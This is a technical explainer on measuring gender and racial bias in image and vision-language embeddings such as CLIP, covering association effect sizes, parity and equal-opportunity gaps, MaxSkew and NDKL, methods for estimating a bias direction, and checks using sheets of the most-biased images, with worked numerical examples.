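The effect size d doesn't depend on how large the scores are. If all four scores in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.55. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with one item per group, d is always 2 or −2 under the n formula. Anyone who reports d should therefore also report the plain difference between the groups, which is 0.08 in the example.

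The effect size can also be zero when an association exists. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives the example of "secretary" and "engineer" having the same relative similarity to "he" and "she". For images, suppose X shows surgeons, Y shows engineers, A shows men and B shows women. If X and Y are both more similar to A than to B by the same amount, d is zero.

*The SAME score* (2022) concludes that a high effect size reliably indicates bias but a low one means little, so the test is a poor way to compare encoders or judge a removal method. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) agrees that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot rule one out. Using cosine similarity also introduces error. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) points out that the shape of the embedding space distorts every test of this family, and proposes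 whitening the embeddings first, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions.

### Outcome gaps

For a classifier that gives pictures a label such as "surgeon", the two most common measures are:

- demographic parity difference: the share of men who receive the label minus the share of women who do;
- equal opportunity difference: the same subtraction, but only among people who should receive the label.

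Suppose the test set has 100 men and 100 women:

| | Surgeons | Surgeons labelled correctly | Others labelled "surgeon" | All labelled "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Women | 20 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The equal opportunity difference is 45/50 − 14/20 = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A perfect classifier would have an equal opportunity difference of zero, but its demographic parity difference would still be 0.30, because more of the men are surgeons. Equal opportunity is therefore the better measure when the label has a correct answer. The underdiagnosis gap that Askari and Golnari measured on chest X-rays is the equal opportunity difference with the sign reversed, since a classifier that finds 90% of the ill patients in a group misses 10%.

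Demographic parity makes more sense when the label should have nothing to do with the group. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) give "a good person" as an example of such a label in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, but they accept that a search for a 19th-century dockworker should mostly return men.

Bias amplification measures whether a model exaggerates a pattern in its data. Wang and colleagues mention a dataset of actions in which women cook twice as often as men, while models trained on it predict cooking three times as often for women. Suppose that 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men cook, and the model predicts 45 and 15. One formula, which Ramos, Hirota and colleagues use in *From Global to Local* (2025), averages the change in rate over all groups a and labels t:

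amplification = average of ± [predicted rate of t in group a − true rate of t in group a]

The sign is positive if a and t occur together more often than chance in the true labels, and negative otherwise. The women's rate rises by 0.05, which counts as +0.05. The men's rate falls by 0.05, but the sign is negative because men cook less often than average, so the fall also counts as +0.05. The amplification for cooking is therefore 0.05.

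This formula measures bias one label at a time. Wang and colleagues instead compare model leakage with dataset leakage, which also captures patterns spread over several labels. A model's random mistakes make gender harder to guess from its predictions, so they first flip true labels at random until the labels are only as accurate as the model's predictions. The amplification is model leakage minus dataset leakage at that accuracy a, or λ_M(a) − λ_D(a). It was about 10 percentage points for a model trained on COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes.

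### Skew in search results

For image search, the simplest measure is the skew of a group among the first k results:

skew = ln(share of the group in the first k results / desired share)

If the first 100 results from a balanced pool include 80 men, the skew for men is ln(0.80 / 0.50) = 0.47. For women, it is ln(0.20 / 0.50) = −0.92. MaxSkew@100 is the larger of the two, 0.47, and researchers usually average it over many neutral queries. Some papers define it differently. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the largest absolute value, which gives 0.92 for the same search.

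The desired share is also a choice. If 70% of the pictures in the pool show men and 80 of the first 100 retrieved do, the skew is ln(0.80 / 0.70) = 0.13 relative to the pool and ln(0.80 / 0.50) = 0.47 relative to an equal split.

The maximum possible MaxSkew depends on the number of groups. It is ln 2 = 0.69 for two equal groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven. Berg and colleagues report a MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race on FairFace, and conclude that CLIP's racial bias is more than twice its gender bias. But the gender score is 34% of its maximum and the race score is 28%, which makes that conclusion doubtful, even though dividing by the maximum is only a rough correction.

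MaxSkew also ignores the order of the first k results. NDKL, short for normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence, takes it into account. It compares the mix of groups with the desired mix after the first result, after the first two, and so on, and gives more weight to the early comparisons:

NDKL = (1/Z) × sum over i of KL(mix in the first i results, desired mix) / log₂(i + 1)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are equal and grows as they differ. Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(i + 1). NDKL is 0.45 for a search that returns man, man, woman, woman and 0.28 for one that returns man, woman, man, woman. MaxSkew@4 is zero for both. Because the weights are larger for earlier places, ten men at the top of a long list add more to NDKL than ten men in places 91 to 100, as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) explains. NDKL can't be negative,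 so it doesn't show which group has the advantage.

These measures are still widely used. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) uses equal opportunity for classification and MaxSkew for search, and *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses MaxSkew and NDKL. The second paper adds ABLE, the harmonic mean of a fairness score and accuracy. A combined score makes methods easier to rank, but two methods with quite different fairness can get the same score, so the separate numbers are still necessary.

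### Association tests on CLIP

Berg and colleagues also tried the association test on CLIP and similar models, but decided against it. They compared text embeddings of phrases with embeddings of face pictures, and found that the effect size changed too much with the encoder, dataset and wording. It had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, and on each dataset small changes in wording were enough to turn a positive result negative. They suggest that a test designed for single words may not suit whole phrases, and they chose MaxSkew and NDKL as more robust.

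That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe CLIP's bias with a single effect size, but there are possible replies. One is that Berg and colleagues compared pictures with text, whereas Steed and Caliskan compared pictures only with other pictures, so problems with wording don't arise. Another is that MaxSkew and NDKL look more stable partly because they can't change sign. MaxSkew is never negative, since one group can only fall short of its share if another exceeds it. If a change of wording turned an advantage for men into an equal advantage for women, the effect size would change sign, but MaxSkew in a balanced pool would stay the same.

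MaxSkew also depends on the dataset. For the same CLIP encoder, Berg and colleagues report 0.233 on FairFace but 0.034 on UTKFace. In a balanced pool, the favoured gender would get about 63% of the results at the first value and 52% at the second.

Better test material helps a little. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models, using words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. Compared with the older material, the variance of the effect sizes fell by 34% in text-only tests, but by just 4.8% overall. Some results still conflicted, as the models associated older people with pleasant things in picture-only tests but younger people in text-only tests. So Berg and colleagues seem right that one effect size can't represent the whole model. An average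 over many phrasings and picture sets, reported with its spread, is more defensible. Encoders without a text side, such as DINOv2, can't be searched by text, so the picture-only test remains useful for them.

### Whether the measures agree

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other on whether bias in an embedding predicts bias in a system's results.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found close agreement between bias measured in the embeddings and bias in retrieval results. In one experiment, they calculated whether each face picture was more similar to pleasant or to unpleasant words. They then used the model to retrieve the 500 best-matching words for the picture and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of those words. Across 114 such analyses of three models, the average rank correlation between the two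 numbers was 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This isn't very surprising, because both numbers come from the same cosine similarities. The agreement varied, however. When the model BLIP-2 was used to retrieve pictures for phrases naming a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men.

Ramos and colleagues found almost no agreement between bias in CLIP models and bias in systems built on them. They took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy, connected each to a language model, and trained the connection so that the combined system could answer questions about pictures and write captions. None of the 28 correlations between bias in the original CLIP models and bias in the answers and captions was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant,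 so the study could have missed moderate relationships. But most of the correlations were weak, plausibly because the extra training left little of the original differences between the models. The average similarity between their embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994 during that training.

These results are compatible. When a system ranks pictures directly by cosine similarity, an association in the embeddings affects the ranking almost automatically. If developers train another model on the embeddings, the association may disappear or change, and the only way to find out is to test the finished system.

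Even a single measure can rank models differently on different pictures. Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 CLIP models by how unequally they matched captions to pictures of men and women. The ranking on the whole dataset had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking on sports pictures and −0.12 with the ranking on pictures of guitars. The model that was fourth least biased overall was the most biased on pictures of guitars. This is another reason to test a model on pictures like those it will be used on.

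### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Value without bias | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone read gender from the embedding? | Balanced accuracy of the best of several probes | 1/K for K groups | Another probe may do better |
| Do the task labels already reveal gender? | Dataset leakage | 50% | Needs equal numbers of men and women |
| Does the encoder tie men to careers and women to families? | Effect size with a permutation test | 0 | A low value proves little |
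| Does a classifier miss more women than men? | Equal opportunity difference | 0 | Needs correct labels |
| Does a label that should be neutral go to men more often? | Demographic parity difference | 0 | Not suitable if the groups really differ |
| Does a model exaggerate its data? | Bias amplification | 0 | Does not detect bias that the data already has |
| Does a search return too many men? | Skew among the results that users see | 0 | Depends on the desired share |
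| Is one group concentrated at the top of the results? | NDKL | Close to 0 | Does not tell which group |

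## Estimating the bias direction

Measuring the strength of a bias is not enough to rank images by it or to subtract it from an embedding. Both require the bias direction b, and five ways of estimating it are common:

| Estimator | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of group means | Two labelled groups | Includes anything else that differs between the groups |
| Main axis of pairs | Pairs that match in everything but the attribute | Returns the background if the pairs do not match |
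| Main axis of per-class differences | Labels for the attribute and for several classes | A class with few pictures can decide the result |
| Weights of a linear probe | Two labelled groups | Points away from the group difference when features are correlated |
| Difference of text prompts | No pictures, but an encoder with a text side | Gender may shift text and images differently |

### Difference of group means

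The simplest estimator subtracts one group's average embedding from the other's and scales the result to length 1:

b = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖

Estimating the bias direction requires no tuning. If m₁ is the average embedding for men and m₂ the average for women, men will tend to have higher bias scores.

A similar formula works for exact ages, so they don't have to be split into "young" and "old". *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each embedding's deviation from the average embedding by its label's deviation from the average label, and averages the products. When the label has only two values, the result points the same way as the difference of means.

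The main weakness of this estimator is that it includes every average difference between the groups, such as age in an unbalanced sample.

The other weakness is noise, which adds up over hundreds of dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the true difference between the groups has length 4. With n pictures per group, the squared error of the estimated difference is about 2 × 512 / n, or 10.24 for n = 100. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is then about 4 / √(16 + 10.24) = 0.78. With 1,000 pictures per group, it rises to 0.97. A few dozen pictures are therefore rarely enough, even if every label is correct.

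### Main axis of pairs

The pair method comes from the work on word embeddings by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its embeddings and took the first principal component of the results, which is the direction along which they vary most. In a formula, b is the leading eigenvector of

C = sum over pairs i, and over both embeddings v in the pair, of (v − μᵢ)(v − μᵢ)ᵀ / 2

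where μᵢ is the midpoint of pair i. Each embedding differs from the midpoint by half the difference between the two. The method therefore finds the direction along which the pairs' differences have the largest mean square. A principal component has no sign, so the user has to flip b if it gives women the higher scores.

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined several word pairs because single pairs are unreliable. They tested pairs on 100 words that crowd workers considered male or female by definition, checking whether each word was closer to the male or the female member of the pair. "She" and "he" classified 92% of the words correctly, but "Mary" and "John" only 75%. The difference vectors of the pairs are not parallel, partly because some words have a second meaning, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Still, one principal component explained most of the variance in the difference vectors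 of ten pairs, whereas for ten random vectors the explained share fell gradually from one component to the next.

The words "daughter" and "son" differ in little besides gender, but random photographs of a woman and a man also differ in background, pose and lighting, which can ruin the estimate of the bias direction.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first records gender. Men average 1 and women −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The second records the background, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. We pair each man with a random woman:

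- On axis 1, the average difference is 2, which contributes 2² = 4 to the mean squared difference. The scatter of the two people adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, for a total of 4.5.
- On axis 2, the average difference is 0, but the scatter of the two backgrounds contributes 3² + 3² = 18.

| Pictures | Estimator | Axis 1 (gender) | Axis 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Pair method (mean squared difference) | 4.5 | 18 | (0, 1), the background |
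| Random pairs | Difference of means | 2 | 0 | (1, 0), gender |
| Matched pairs | Pair method (mean squared difference) | 4.5 | 0.25 | (1, 0), gender |
| Matched pairs | Difference of means | 2 | 0 | (1, 0), gender |

With random pairs, the pair method finds the background direction, and a bias score along it predicts gender no better than chance. On the same pictures, the difference of means finds the gender direction, apart from sampling error, and a threshold at zero on the score classifies the gender of 97.7% of people correctly. Adding more random pairs does not help the pair method, because the mean squared difference on axis 2 stays at 18.

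Matched pairs help. The third row is for pairs whose two pictures have nearly the same background. The difference on axis 2 is then assumed to have a standard deviation of only 0.5, so its mean square is 0.25, far below 4.5. A looser match also works. If ρ is the correlation between the backgrounds within a pair, the mean square on axis 2 is 18(1 − ρ). This is below 4.5 whenever ρ is above 0.75, and the pair method then returns gender.

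The difference of means does not depend on who is paired with whom, because the average of the pairs' differences equals the difference between the group averages. Matching only reduces its noise. With 100 pairs, the typical error on axis 2 falls from √(18/100) = 0.42 to √(0.25/100) = 0.05. So even with matched pairs, the difference of means is the safer choice for a single direction. The pair method is more useful for finding further directions along which the attribute varies.

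This is a practical concern because *A Multibias-mitigated and Sentiment Knowledge Enriched Transformer for Debiasing* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applied the pair formula to randomly selected faces from IMDB-WIKI. Synthetic pairs generated from the same random seed, as in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), are better.

A dominant first component doesn't show that the pairs matched well. In the example, the background dominates because the pairs matched poorly. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, observed something similar when they shuffled the gender pairs in word embeddings, so that words were no longer paired with their counterparts. The words at the extremes of the first component were still related to gender, but "she" and "his" were at the same end. For some word lists, the first component explained more of the variance after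 shuffling than before.

Standard routines for principal component analysis (PCA) first subtract the average of their inputs. This doesn't change the pair-centred embeddings, which already average zero. But if the inputs are the differences "man minus woman", the routine subtracts the average difference, which is what we are trying to find. For example, if every pair differed by (2, 0), only zeros would be left.

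### Main axis of per-class differences

Thong and Snoek avoid the need for matched pairs by averaging. For each class y that a classifier should recognise, they compute two prototypes, which are the average embeddings of the training pictures in that class with each value v of the protected attribute:

μᵥ(y) = average embedding of the pictures in class y with attribute value v

δ(y) = μ₁(y) − μ₀(y)

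The bias direction b is the first principal component of the differences δ(y) over all classes. If each prototype in the worked example averaged 100 pictures, the mean squared difference on axis 2 would fall from 18 to 0.18, while on axis 1 it would stay at about 4, so the first component would be gender. Comparing pictures within a class also keeps b from reflecting imbalances in the sample, such as more of the surgeons being men.

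Thong and Snoek found evidence for a common direction using CIFAR-10S, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. In five of the classes, 95% of the training pictures are grey and 5% coloured, and in the other five the proportions are reversed. Thong and Snoek computed the difference between the grey and coloured prototypes for each class, then measured how unequally the principal components of these ten differences shared the variance. Their measure was skewness, which is high when one component explains far more than the rest. It was 2.63 for the real differences and 0.23 for random ones. With the usual formula, the maximum for ten shares is 2.67, so nearly all the variance lay along one direction.

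That is convincing evidence for a colour direction. The case for a gender direction is weaker, because removing colour changes every picture in much the same way, while the visible differences between men and women depend on clothing, pose and how much of the person is in view. Thong and Snoek report the skewness only for CIFAR-10S.

They then built a classifier with two heads, each trained on pictures with one value of the attribute. For a new picture, the classifier adds up the two heads' predictions, so it doesn't need the attribute as input. After training, they estimated b again and subtracted from each embedding its projection onto b. On CIFAR-10S, the two-headed design alone lowered the skewness from 2.63 to 1.87, and the subtraction lowered it to 0.54. Part of the second drop follows from the method itself, since the subtraction removes the component that stood out.

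On CelebA, they used gender as the protected attribute and tested predictions of 34 other labels:

| Method | Mean average precision | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 74.7 | 23.32 | 24.34 |
| Adversarial training | 71.9 | 23.73 | 28.66 |
| Earlier two-headed classifier | 75.4 | 17.74 | 14.87 |
| Thong and Snoek, before subtraction | 76.3 | 11.97 | 10.18 |
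| Thong and Snoek, after subtraction | 75.3 | 6.71 | 6.73 |

All values are percentages. Mean average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a label above those without it, so higher is better. The gaps are the absolute demographic parity and equal opportunity differences, averaged over the labels.

Subtracting the direction reduced the parity gap from 11.97 to 6.71 and lowered precision by one point. A smaller parity gap is not always an improvement here, because labels such as "Wearing Lipstick" apply more often to women. The equal opportunity gap also fell, which is a better sign. However, most of the total improvement over the ordinary classifier came from the new design and training, so someone who works with a fixed encoder can't count on that part.

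Adversarial training trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the embedding, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. On CelebA, it did worse than ordinary training on all three reported measures. On CIFAR-10S, two versions reached 83.8% and 84.1% accuracy, against 88.5% for ordinary training, and both had larger fairness gaps. Thong and Snoek's explanation is that blurring the attribute also blurs the boundaries between the classes.

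Adversarial training did better in Thong and Snoek's third experiment. They trained gender classifiers on IMDB faces in which all the women were under 30 and all the men were 40 or older. On a test set with young and old people of both genders, an adversarial method reached 86.66% accuracy, compared with 84.42% for ordinary training and 88.73% for their own design. So adversarial training can help when the bias is extreme.

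Thong and Snoek did not subtract a direction in that experiment, because two classes give only two differences, too few for a useful PCA. They could have averaged the two differences, which amounts to a difference of means in which every class has equal weight.

Rare combinations can also distort the estimate, because PCA weights each difference by its squared length, and one large, noisy difference can outweigh many small, consistent ones. Suppose eight classes have the difference (2, 0) and a ninth, with few pictures, has (0, 6). The squares add up to 32 on axis 1 and 36 on axis 2, so PCA returns the direction of the ninth class alone. Scaling every difference to length 1 first changes the totals to 8 and 1, so PCA returns axis 1. In CelebA, 99.8% of the training pictures labelled "Bald" show men. Since a large share of the "Bald" labels are wrong, the prototype for bald women may consist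 mostly of labelling errors. It is better to leave out classes with very few pictures on one side of the attribute.

### Weights of a linear probe

The weights w of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, are another candidate for b, and anyone who has measured leakage already has such a probe. But w is the direction that best separates the groups, which may not be the direction in which they differ.

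For normally distributed groups with the same covariance, the weights are proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

The matrix Σ is the covariance within the groups, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) gives this formula for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic way to separate two groups. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds that logistic regression, the most common probe, has the same direction under these conditions given unlimited data. If all the numbers vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ does not change the direction, so the probe has the same direction as the difference of means.

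The difference of means and the probe's weights can point in different directions when the numbers in an embedding are correlated. Suppose men average (1, 0) and women (−1, 0), and within each group both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means points along (1, 0), but the probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away.

The second number has the same average for both groups, so it can't be used by itself to predict gender. But when it is high, the first number is usually high too, for reasons unrelated to gender. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first corrects for this and raises accuracy from 84% to 95%.

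That makes w better than the difference of means for detecting the attribute, but a worse direction to remove. Subtracting the projection on w leaves the group averages 1.25 apart, down from 2, and a new probe still reaches 68% accuracy. Subtracting the projection on the difference of means makes the averages equal and reduces every linear probe to 50% accuracy. In general, if c is the cosine between the removed direction and the true difference, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the difference remains. For w, c is 0.78, so 62% remains.

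*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of language models, concludes from a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that, for two groups, the difference between their means is the only single direction whose removal prevents a linear probe from distinguishing them. Methods that remove directions found by probes therefore have to repeat the removal, training a new probe each time.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two estimators on image classifiers in cases where they knew the true direction. For example, they added a timestamp to some pictures of skin cancer and subtracted the embedding of each original picture from the embedding of its timestamped version. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear probe were, in every convolutional layer of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The probe separated the pictures better, as the theory predicts.

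They also retrained the networks to ignore the estimated direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence behind the predictions fell from 62% to 26% when the direction was estimated with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best of four kinds of probe. In two other networks, the choice of estimator changed the share by at most three percentage points.

The probe's weights have further drawbacks. They depend on the units, since multiplying one of the embedding's numbers by 1,000 divides its weight by about 1,000. According to Pahde and colleagues, they also depend on the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and, when data are scarce, on the random seed. Regularisation does have one benefit here. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes a family of directions

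w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

that runs from the probe at λ = 0 to the difference of means as λ grows. In the example above, λ = 1 reduces the angle from 39 to 22 degrees.

How much the choice matters depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in two language models. The average cosine between them was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases. In the fourth, the groups overlapped more and the average was 0.80, so a subtraction would leave 60% of the group difference.

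The probe is usually better for detecting an attribute. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), another study of language models, logistic regression separated held-out examples perfectly in 67% of cases, compared with 17% for the difference of means. For some concepts, such as causation, the difference of means did clearly worse even though a linear probe could detect them. So it makes sense to use the probe to measure leakage and the difference of means to subtract the attribute.

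### Difference of text prompts

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a bias direction can be estimated from text alone, without labelled pictures of people. The simplest method is to embed "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", subtract one embedding from the other and scale the result to length 1.

An early example is CLIP-Lite, a model similar to CLIP that needs less training data. Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) argue in *CLIP-Lite* that collecting pictures that capture the concept of gender is difficult and even problematic, whereas a sentence expresses it easily. They put word pairs such as "boy" and "girl" into simple sentences such as "I am a boy", embedded the sentences, and used PCA to estimate a gender subspace. They then subtracted each image embedding's projection onto this subspace from the embedding.

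To test the result, they used ten sentences about men and ten about women to search 16,225 pictures of men and 6,601 pictures of women. The table gives the average similarity between the sentences and the ten best matches in each group:

| Pictures | Sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Male | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Men | Female | 0.042 | 0.068 |
| Women | Male | 0.057 | 0.067 |
| Women | Female | 0.089 | 0.062 |

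Before the subtraction, pictures of men matched male sentences better than female ones by 0.043. Afterwards the gap was 0.001. For pictures of women, the gap went from 0.032 in favour of female sentences to 0.005 in favour of male ones. However, the test sentences came from the same set as the sentences used to define the subspace, so a drop was to be expected. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on the altered image embeddings could still predict gender.

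A bias direction estimated from text may not fit images, because gender may shift image embeddings in a different direction from text embeddings. Images contain visual cues, such as hairstyle or camera angle, that the words "man" and "woman" don't capture. CLIP also has a modality gap, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) measures as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. The gap itself does no harm here, since a constant offset cancels when we subtract one text embedding from another.

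*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found in one test that debiasing only CLIP's image encoder closed the gender gap completely, while debiasing only the text encoder left a gap of 0.052. In PaliGemma2, another model for images and text, the text encoder was the main source of the bias. For CLIP, then, it is worth computing the cosine between the text direction and a difference of means from labelled pictures before relying on text alone.

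The estimated direction also depends on how the prompts are worded. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* has a language model write several versions of each prompt, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor", and averages their embeddings. On Flickr30K images, the method reduced MaxSkew@1000 from 0.203 to 0.134 with one prompt per gender, and to 0.118 with the additional versions. The prompts also depend on the search, so searches for doctors and for nurses use separate directions.

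The same paper warns against projecting out the prompt embeddings instead of their difference. Suppose "male doctor" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "female doctor" has (0.8, −0.6), where the first number stands for "doctor" and the second for gender. Their difference is (0, 1.2), which contains only gender. But the two embeddings span the whole plane, so projecting both out would also remove "doctor".

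### Attributes with several values

One direction is enough to describe the difference between two group averages, but three groups may need two directions. Suppose the averages are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of a triangle. Removing the component along axis 1 puts the first group's average midway between the other two, but those two are still 1.74 apart on axis 2, so a linear probe can still tell those two groups apart.

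With K groups, the differences between the group averages span at most K − 1 dimensions. FairFace's seven racial groups therefore need up to six directions, which together form a bias subspace. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for linear erasure and shows that erasure succeeds exactly when it removes every direction in which the embedding covaries with any of the group labels. If only one direction can be removed, *The Geometry of Truth* suggests the one with the strongest covariance, which is the top left singular vector of the covariance matrix between embeddings and labels. Group information can still be read from the other directions.

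To compute the subspace, subtract the mean of the K group averages from each of them and apply a singular value decomposition, which returns perpendicular unit vectors b₁, b₂ and so on. The part of an embedding v inside the subspace is then

(v · b₁) b₁ + (v · b₂) b₂ + …

This formula works only if the vectors are perpendicular. The differences between groups usually aren't, so using them directly would subtract the part they share more than once.

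Age may need fewer directions than its number of bins suggests. If people's embeddings moved along a straight line as they aged, one direction would be enough for all nine of FairFace's age bins. But people change differently from childhood to adulthood than from adulthood to old age, so the path is probably curved. Gender and age with two values each make four groups, which can need up to three directions, but two are enough if age has the same effect for men and women.

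### Checking the direction

Every estimator returns a unit vector, even from pure noise, so the vector needs testing before anyone uses it. Four checks catch most mistakes.

To check by resampling how noisy the estimate of b is, you can divide the people at random into two halves, estimate b from each half and compute the cosine between the two estimates, repeating this about 20 times. All pictures of one person have to go into the same half, or the cosine will be too high. In the 512-dimensional example with 100 pictures per group in each half, the cosine would be about 0.61. Its square root, 0.78, is roughly the cosine between each half's estimate and the direction that unlimited data would give. With 1,000 pictures per group, the cosine between the halves would be 0.94. A high cosine rules out noise but not confounders such as an age difference or neckties, because both halves contain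 them.

**Random labels.** Another check is to shuffle the gender labels, estimate the difference of means again and compare its length before scaling with the length from the real labels. In the same example with 100 pictures per group, the length would be about 5.1 with the real labels and 3.2 with shuffled ones. If the two lengths are close, the direction is mostly noise. Swapping the labels within a pair doesn't affect the pair method, because the formula squares the differences, so the right control there is to pair men with men and women with women. In the worked example, these pairs have mean squared differences of 0.5 on axis 1 and 18 on axis 2, so they give the same background direction as the mixed pairs. A direction that same-gender pairs also produce can't be gender, so this control reveals the mistake.

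The bias direction b can be tested on people whose pictures were not used to estimate it, by checking how well their bias scores separate men from women. A difference of means may separate them somewhat less well than a probe and still be no worse a direction to remove. Scores can also be compared within one gender. If old women score much higher than young women, b contains age.

**A second dataset**, ideally with a different kind of picture, gives another estimate of b to compare with the first by cosine. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09, so 0.3 is far above chance. But even 0.9 is modest for removal, because by the formula above, subtracting the first direction would leave √(1 − 0.9²) = 44% of the group difference in the second dataset.

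*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* reports that debiasing methods fitted on face datasets such as FairFace worked poorly on pictures of whole scenes, including those in FACET. FACET's terms prohibit training, so it is safer to estimate the direction on another dataset and then score FACET's pictures along it.

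## Finding and displaying the most-biased images

Looking at the images with the most extreme bias scores is a quick way to find out whether a bias direction represents gender, neckties or studio lighting. Nobody can tell by reading the direction itself, which is a list of several hundred numbers.

### Making a sheet

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of images that played no part in estimating b.
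2. Give each image a bias score, either v · b or the cosine between v and b.
3. Sort the images by score.
4. Take the K images at each end, for instance 50, with at most one picture of any person.
5. Put the two groups side by side on a sheet, with some images from the middle of the ranking between them.
6. Make the same kind of sheet for several random directions.

It matters that the images are new, meaning that they weren't used to estimate b, because each image used in the estimate shifts b towards itself. In the earlier example with 512 independent numbers and 100 pictures per group, this raises the score of each man in the sample by about 1, which is one standard deviation. A sheet that mixes old and new images would therefore show mostly old ones.

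Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) sorted images this way in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to check directions they had estimated from example pictures of a concept. The three pictures of stripes that ranked highest along a "CEO" direction showed pinstripes, and the three pictures of neckties that ranked highest along a "model women" direction showed women wearing neckties. The pinstripes suggest that the "CEO" direction partly represents business suits, which matters to anyone planning to subtract it.

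People easily see what they expect in a sheet, so it helps to ask someone who doesn't know its purpose to describe how the two ends differ. It also helps to count how often an attribute appears and compare that with its rate in the whole collection. Suppose 30 of the 50 images at the male end show neckties. If 60% of all the men in the collection wear one, the neckties may appear only because the images show men. If only 15% do, b probably encodes neckties as well as gender.

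The random directions are needed because the images at either end of any ranking often have something in common. Kim and colleagues typically repeat the estimate 500 times with different random images and test whether the results are consistent. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gets its random directions by comparing pairs of random image sets. For a difference of means, the equivalent is to split the images into two random groups with the same number of men in each, and subtract one average from the other. This is a better control than a list of random numbers because the resulting direction tends to follow whatever varies most in the collection, such as the background. If the "gender" sheet looks like the sheets for these random directions, the gender estimate has probably picked up the background too.

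A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the true gender direction. In the 512-dimensional example, the cosine between them is typically about 0.04. Even this small overlap is enough to give one gender about 61 of the top 100 places in a balanced collection of 10,000 pictures. It is therefore better to make about 20 random sheets and compare the gender sheet with their whole range.

### Cosine or projection length

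The projection length v · b equals ‖v‖ times the cosine. If every embedding has length 1, as in many systems, the two scores are identical. Otherwise, ranking by projection length tends to put long embeddings at both ends of the ranking.

| Picture | Length of v | Cosine with b | Projection length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Blurred | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The sharp picture ranks higher by projection length and the blurred one by cosine.

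In face recognition, embedding length varies with image quality. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) found a correlation of 0.52 between the lengths of 1,534 embeddings and an automatic image quality score, and *MagFace* (2021) uses length to rank face images by quality. *FunFace* (2026) found that the length of AdaFace embeddings rises with a picture's usefulness for recognition among poor pictures, but falls with it among good ones. Still, a sheet ranked by projection length may contain unusually sharp pictures for reasons unrelated to gender.

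Cosine has a different weakness, since its ranking depends on where the origin lies. Let b = (1, 0), and let two images have the embeddings (1, 6) and (0.9, 4). Their cosines with b are 0.16 and 0.22, so the second image ranks higher. If the average embedding of the collection is (0, 5), subtracting it gives (1, 1) and (0.9, −1), with cosines of 0.71 and 0.67, so the first image ranks higher. Subtracting the average doesn't change the order by projection length, because it shifts every score by the same amount, which is zero here.

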